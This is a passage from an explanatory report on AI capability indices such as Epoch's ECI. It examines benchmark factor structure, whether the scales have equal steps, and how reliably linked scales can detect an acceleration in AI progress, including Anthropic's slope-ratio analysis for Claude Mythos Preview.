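| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |

The number of dimensions a study finds depends on its rule for keeping a dimension, as well as on the models and tests. Maimon and colleagues, for example, used a more lenient rule than Zhu. The studies agree more closely that one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models and that smaller ones account for some of the rest.

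### Models with different strengths

The smaller dimensions partly reflect differences between developers. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to essentially the same scores as Ho and colleagues. The first component was general capability, and he called the second "Claudiness" because it describes a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models, which is strong in coding but weaker in vision and mathematics. Four of the top five models on Zeng and Papailiopoulos' second dimension are also Claude models.

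The same differences appear in the one-number scale's errors. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. But on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies concentrate on different skills.

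Such differences can distort a link when one company supplies most of the models that took both tests. Suppose Claude models do 0.5 logits better on a new coding test than their general ability implies, and Gemini models do 0.5 logits worse. A link through Claude models alone would make the test look one logit easier than a link through Gemini models alone.

### Four axes and human test takers

A single number is harder to defend when people and models are placed on the same scale. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models can fit both results.

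In 2026, researchers built a Bayesian version of the ECI with four abilities for each test taker instead of one. They included nine levels of human performance, from an average person to committees of experts. Leaving guessing aside, the expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where σ is the usual S-curve, the θs are the four abilities, the as show how much the benchmark depends on each, and d sets its difficulty. The researchers named the resulting axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The best models were above every human level on the science axis but below the experts on fluid intelligence.

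The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version. Part of that gain probably comes from including people, so it does not show that four axes are necessary to describe the models alone.

The axes are also uncertain, because only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs produced one set of axes only after the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill, and that new models in a family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. The second assumption is a drawback for measuring progress, because it builds some of the expected progress into the scale.

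The eight benchmarks that most clearly define the legacy axis have no results for models released after mid-2024, so they have too few models in common with newer tests. The newest models' positions on this axis therefore come from the analysis's assumptions rather than from their scores. Running the old benchmarks on current models would show whether the axis reflects a separate skill or only a gap in the data.

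### How progress over time can create a general factor

A dominant first component does not prove that benchmarks measure one skill. Suppose 12 benchmarks test 12 unrelated skills, and developers improve all of them every year. A model's result on benchmark j is then

xⱼ = t + eⱼ

where t depends only on the release date and eⱼ is the model's particular strength or weakness on that skill. If the eⱼ are unrelated, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

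r = var(t) / (var(t) + var(e))

and the first component accounts for (1 + 11r)/12 of the variation. If release dates contribute four times as much variation as the individual strengths, r is 0.8 and the first component accounts for 82%. That is slightly more than in Zhu's data, although the 12 skills have nothing in common except that they improved over the same years. Among models released on the same day, the correlations would be zero.

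Zhu tested how much of the general factor comes from this effect. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. After he removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 14.9-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The usual rule still kept one factor, which suggests that some models are better across benchmarks than others of the same age.

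Model size could be another common cause, because a small model usually does worse on everything than a large one released the same day. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusted the scores on an older leaderboard for those predicted by a scaling law, a formula linking performance to scale. According to Zhu, this reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. That is still substantial, so neither time nor scale seems to explain the whole general factor.

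These adjustments also remove real progress, since newer and larger models are usually better. They help test whether skills are distinct, but they don't show that the improvement is an illusion.

### When new tests change the mix of skills

Skills that used to improve together may stop doing so. Suppose an old test depends 80% on mathematics and 20% on coding, and its successor depends 40% on mathematics and 60% on coding. As long as models gain one unit a year in both skills, scores on both tests rise by one unit a year, and an analyst can link the tests without detecting a problem.

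Then developers shift their effort, so that mathematics improves by 0.5 units a year and coding by 1.5. The average is still 1.0, but the old test would show a gain of 0.7 units a year and the new one a gain of 1.1. Progress would seem to slow if the old test stayed in use and to speed up if the new one replaced it. A factor analysis of the earlier models would not have predicted the difference, because their two skills rose together.

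Evaluators could look for such a shift before linking the tests. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that rates individual questions on 18 kinds of demand to show which capabilities a benchmark requires. Comparing these ratings for an old benchmark and its successor would reveal a change in the mix of demands, even if the correlations between current models' scores did not.

### The argument that capability has no good vertical axis

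Even a scale that measures only one ability may not have equal steps. On an interval scale such as temperature in degrees Celsius, a rise from 10 to 20 is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores is meaningful. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that existing measures of AI capability are closer to ordinal, so they can't establish whether progress is steady, slowing or accelerating.

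The analyst chooses the shape of the curve that converts scores into ability. As Lewis points out, Ho and colleagues' cut-off straight line fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did, but the two give different distances between models. Going from 50% to 73% is the same gain in ability as going from 88% to 95% on the S-curve, but about three times as large on the straight line.

The choice of curve is part of a wider problem. Suppose the expected score of a model with ability θ on benchmark b is F_b(θ), where F_b is any increasing curve. Now replace the ability scale with another one that keeps the same order:

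φ = g(θ), where g is any strictly increasing function

and adjust each benchmark's curve to match:

G_b(φ) = F_b(g⁻¹(φ))

The expected score on the new scale is then

G_b(g(θ)) = F_b(g⁻¹(g(θ))) = F_b(θ)

Every predicted score is the same as before, so benchmark results cannot be evidence for one scale over the other. But the trends can look very different. In the next table, ability rises by one unit a year, and the benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2. The bent scale leaves abilities up to 2 unchanged and doubles the size of each step above 2. The exponential scale replaces each ability θ with e^θ.

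| Year | Expected score | Original scale | Bent scale | Exponential scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 73% | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 88% | 4 | 6 | 55 |

The same scores show steady progress on the original scale, a sudden doubling of speed in year 2 on the bent scale, and growth that keeps accelerating on the exponential scale.

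The ECI avoids this ambiguity by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. The bent scale violates this assumption, because it would make this benchmark's curve half as steep just above 50% as just below it. But Lewis doubts that the assumption holds for every benchmark. Without it, analysts can use Mokken scaling, which gives the order of the models but not the distances between them.

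More data could help researchers choose between curve shapes. Lewis notes that chess ratings switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks have far fewer results, and the results near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most, are especially noisy.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a relatively minor problem for the overall picture. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index. Ranks would still be a poor measure of the speed of progress, because they depend on how often developers release models. If a developer splits one large upgrade into ten small releases, the last one is ten places above the old leader instead of one.

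### Benchmarks that follow the models

Lewis is more concerned that designers choose benchmarks in response to the models. A new test is useful to them only if it separates current models or those expected soon, so the tests change along with the models they measure. When models became better at reasoning, for instance, designers produced many more tests of reasoning. The new tests can bias a general scale toward the newer models' strengths.

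As evidence, Lewis reports that ECI benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. He suggests that such a tilt could explain part of an apparent speed-up in 2024. But he acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because the newer tests may simply separate models better, in which case the ECI would handle them correctly. The slopes of the older tests may also be less reliable, since most of the models in the data are recent and score near the ceiling on them.

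Giving every benchmark the same slope, as the Rasch model does, would solve part of the problem, because a unit of ability would then mean the same on every benchmark. Lewis replies that these units would still be equal steps in answering benchmark questions, not in the skill the questions are meant to test. A gain of one logit on a mathematics test need not represent a fixed amount of mathematical ability.

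Time horizons have a natural unit, but they have the same problem. In the figures Lewis uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every extra minute represented the same gain in capability, that update would be a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder, so exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady growth in ability.

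### What accurate predictions can establish

The main reply is that a scale can be useful without having equal steps. A reader commenting on Lewis's post points out that engineers judge a measurement by whether it predicts the outcomes they need. The ECI can be judged this way, because Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark.

Published scores predict one another well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos' method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. When they tested it on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five of the new model's scores, the median error was 4.8 points. Results like these show that benchmarks share a lot of information, and can help evaluators decide which tests are worth running.

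Accurate predictions don't show that the steps on the scale are equal, because the scale and the curves can be changed together without changing any prediction. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos replaced each score with its rank among the models on that benchmark, which discards the distances between scores, the median error was 4.66 points, compared with 4.62 for logits. Predictive accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the spacing of logits to that of ranks.

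A scale that accurately predicts results on held-out benchmarks may not predict performance outside benchmarks, or on a future test that requires a new skill. Each kind of prediction needs its own check, such as comparing the scale with results from real work.

Critics of a single scale recommend more concrete measures. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking specific milestones and putting sample outputs from old and new models side by side. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary, since people already care about money and jobs. Revenue in dollars has equal steps, but it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product.

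Measuring the gap between models as a time lag avoids the problem of unequal steps. If an open-weight model reaches the level that the best closed model reached eight months earlier, the lag is eight months on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. Choosing a different curve therefore doesn't change the lag, although using benchmarks that favour one of the two models still can.

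## Simulations and developers' reports: can a linked scale reveal acceleration?

If AI systems took over much of the work of AI research, progress could speed up sharply, and governments and developers would want to know within months. A single benchmark is a poor way to detect this, because its scores rise fastest when models reach the steep part of its curve, whether or not progress has sped up. A scale that links many benchmarks should do better, provided that equal steps on the scale represent roughly equal gains in capability. Ho and colleagues tested this approach with simulated data, and Anthropic has used a similar scale in its safety reports.

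### A simulated doubling of pace

Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which they knew when progress sped up. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years. Capability rises at a constant rate until the start of 2027, when the rate doubles, while the difficulty of 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the analysis keeps only scores between 5% and 95%.

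The team then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. They fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier models' estimated capabilities over time, and estimated the date where the lines meet as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. The team also varied the conditions:

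| Condition | Values tried | Effect on the time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | From half to four times the baseline | 4.1 times as long at the highest noise as at the lowest |
| Share of models that speed up | 25% or 100% | 27% shorter when all models speed up |
| Size of the speed-up | 2, 4 or 8 times | Small, with 4 times detected slightly sooner than 2 or 8 |

Surprisingly, an eightfold speed-up is no easier to detect than a twofold one. This may be because models saturate the benchmarks too quickly. At eight times the old pace, they would make two years of ordinary progress in three months, so few of their scores would stay below 95%.

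Detection would probably take longer with real data. The simulated scores follow the same S-curve that the method fits, and the simulation doesn't include changes to the harness or developers training for a test. Real records are also sparse. In Epoch AI's data, a new model set a record on the ECI about every seven or eight weeks between September 2024 and June 2026, so three months would supply only one or two. Epoch AI also notes that a real acceleration may be gradual, while the method is designed to detect a single sharp break.

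### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues also simulated histories with no acceleration. The method still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. In announcing the paper, Epoch AI wrote that the method could "reliably detect" a doubling within two to three months, but did not mention the false alarms.

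Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has really doubled, and that the method never misses a real doubling. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 involve a real doubling, and all of them trigger an alarm. The other 900 produce 342 false alarms. Of the 442 alarms, 100 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a real doubling from 10% to about 23%.

| False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm, starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
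|---|---|---|
| 14% | 44% | 75% |
| 38% | 23% | 53% |
| 54% | 17% | 44% |

If the starting probability of a doubling is 10%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 11% for an alarm to be right half the time. The absence of an alarm is more informative. Even if the method detected only 80% of real doublings, getting no alarm would lower the probability from 10% to about 3.5%.

False alarms are common partly because a short run of models gives a very uncertain slope. The 13 record-setting models on Epoch's latest trend line typically lie about 1.2 points from it. With that much scatter, the slope of a line through three models spread over three months has a standard error of about 7 points a year, half the actual rate of progress. Nine models spread over a year would reduce the error to about 1.2 points a year. Letting the program choose the break makes false alarms more common, because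 it tends to pick a date after which a few models happened to do unusually well.

Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. They suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for analysts who check data repeatedly as it arrives.

### The break in 2024

When applied to real scores, the method placed a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year after it, a ratio of 1.95. That ratio is just below the team's threshold of 2, so it would not have triggered an alarm.

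Epoch AI has since repeated the analysis on the ECI. The table converts Ho and colleagues' rates to ECI points, at about 24 points per unit of their scale.

| Analysis | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 | 14 | 2.2 | Separate lines for models with and without reasoning |

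The three estimates agree closely, but they are not independent because they share most of their data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the source of the middle row, rests on 17 record-setting models. Its 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Two lines fitted the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity, and did so in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty. A speed-up is therefore likely, but the pace could have risen by as little as a third or as much as tripled.

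The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch's fitting method can explain this gap. In its September 2026 analysis, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models and is steeper. A fit that forces the two lines to meet must place the break where they cross, around February 2024, even though the jump came seven months later.

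Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape of the trend more thoroughly. It compared eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential and separate lines for reasoning models and other models, by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. The separate lines did best overall on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On these measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence about what form the speed-up took.

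The result also depends on the benchmarks. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in trend. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Epoch warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

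The frontier has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to mid-November 2026, gives an index value of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Epoch reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 that month, which is at the upper edge of the interval. One model at the edge is weak evidence of another acceleration, especially since later revisions to the index may have moved the whole scale.

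### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic began using such a trend in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on how it tested the model and what risks it found. An outside summary of the card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own, combined with Epoch's public data. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets, so values on the internal index are not directly comparable with public ones.

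Anthropic divides the trend at an earlier model and calculates the slope ratio, which is the rate of progress after that model divided by the rate before it. According to the summary, the result for Mythos Preview depended heavily on where the trend was divided:

| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
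| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 is the least reliable, because Mythos Preview is the only frontier model after that break. Ordinary progress over two months is about 2.6 points, so for two models that far apart, overestimating the later one's score by 2.6 points would double the slope. On the public index, the best models' 90% intervals extend about three points each way, although models share part of that error. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain.

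In the card, Anthropic concludes that the trend bends upward at Mythos Preview, though the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and method. It attributes the bend to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from AI models. The company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research and development, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this judgment mainly on its own daily use, in which the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, and used the slope ratio as supporting evidence.

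Later models have added little to the trend. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about Mythos Preview, quotes figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above, within the margin of error. It also scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not extend the frontier or directly affect the slope ratio. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either.

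Evaluators need new frontier models to tell whether a bend in the trend continues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as advancing the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. A model that advances the frontier is a much better test of the trend than Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

### How a faulty link can imitate or hide a speed-up

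A linking error matters most when analysts want a quick answer. Suppose capability normally rises by 14 points a year, and a new benchmark is added to the scale with the wrong difficulty, so that models measured mainly on it score three points too high or too low. The table shows the apparent speed-up when an analyst compares models from the start and end of a period and the error affects only the later models' scores.

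| Period | Normal gain, in points | Pace unchanged, scores 3 points too high | Pace doubled, scores 3 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 7 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 14 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 28 | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |

Over three months, the faulty link makes steady progress look like a near doubling, or hides a real doubling almost completely. After a year, steady progress and a real doubling are easy to tell apart. An early warning system therefore needs much more accurate links than a historical record does.

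Waiting does not help if the link stretches the scale. If a unit of ability counts for 1.2 units on the newer tests, as Costa estimated for METR's two sets of tasks, a real 1.7-fold speed-up will look like a 2.0-fold one for as long as those tests are in use. A link that shrinks the scale could hide an acceleration for just as long.

The best way to check an apparent acceleration is to look for it on tests that did not change. If progress really sped up, benchmarks that were neither too easy nor too hard for models before and after the break should each show it. Epoch's mathematics index comes close to such a check, because Epoch used IRT to estimate it from answers to individual questions instead of from benchmark totals. Its agreement with the ECI makes it less likely that the 2024 break came from pooling total scores, at least in mathematics.

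### From a faster trend to its cause

Even a perfectly linked scale could not show that AI caused a speed-up. Developers may have used more computing power, found better methods themselves or concentrated on skills that benchmarks measure.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods, using

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computing power used to train it, k is the gain from more computing power and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes. On their central estimate, better methods add about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the total 0.55, and cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. However, their range for that cut runs from no reduction to fiftyfold, so even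 a large change in the pace of research could go unnoticed.

These figures also show that a threshold of 2 may be too high. If AI doubled the yearly gain from better methods to 0.6 units while the contribution of computing power stayed at 0.25, the total would rise from 0.55 to 0.85 units a year, a speed-up of about 1.5 times, which would not trigger the alarm. Even a precise estimate of b could not show whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

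A model's score reflects the research that went into building it, so any help the model gives researchers shows up only in later models' scores. The reader who quoted the Opus 4.7 card argued that Mythos Preview had probably not sped up Anthropic's research much, because Opus 4.7 stayed on the old trend. The trend is weak evidence for this, since much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably finished before Mythos Preview could have contributed.

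Outsiders can check some of the evidence for acceleration. METR's time horizons also suggest a speed-up in 2024, of about 1.4 times by Epoch's estimate. If two scales each had a 38% false-alarm rate and their errors were unrelated, alarms on both would raise a 10% probability of acceleration to about 43%. In practice the errors are related, because the scales cover many of the same models, both lean toward software work, and the ECI now includes METR's horizons.

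Anthropic's internal scale is harder to check because most of its benchmarks are private. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the public index, although Epoch had not published an official score. The disagreement could come from Anthropic's choice of tests, from the sparse links between its data and Epoch's, or from skills that public benchmarks miss. Running Mythos Preview and several earlier Claude models on the same new public tests would help distinguish these explanations.

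Todd also looks for signs outside benchmarks, such as the price of computing power, which should rise if methods improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Prices also depend on demand from ordinary users, so a rise wouldn't reveal the cause either. The most direct evidence is how much work AI does inside the companies that build it. Anthropic relied mainly on this when judging Mythos Preview, but acknowledged that it is hard to show others the basis for its judgement.
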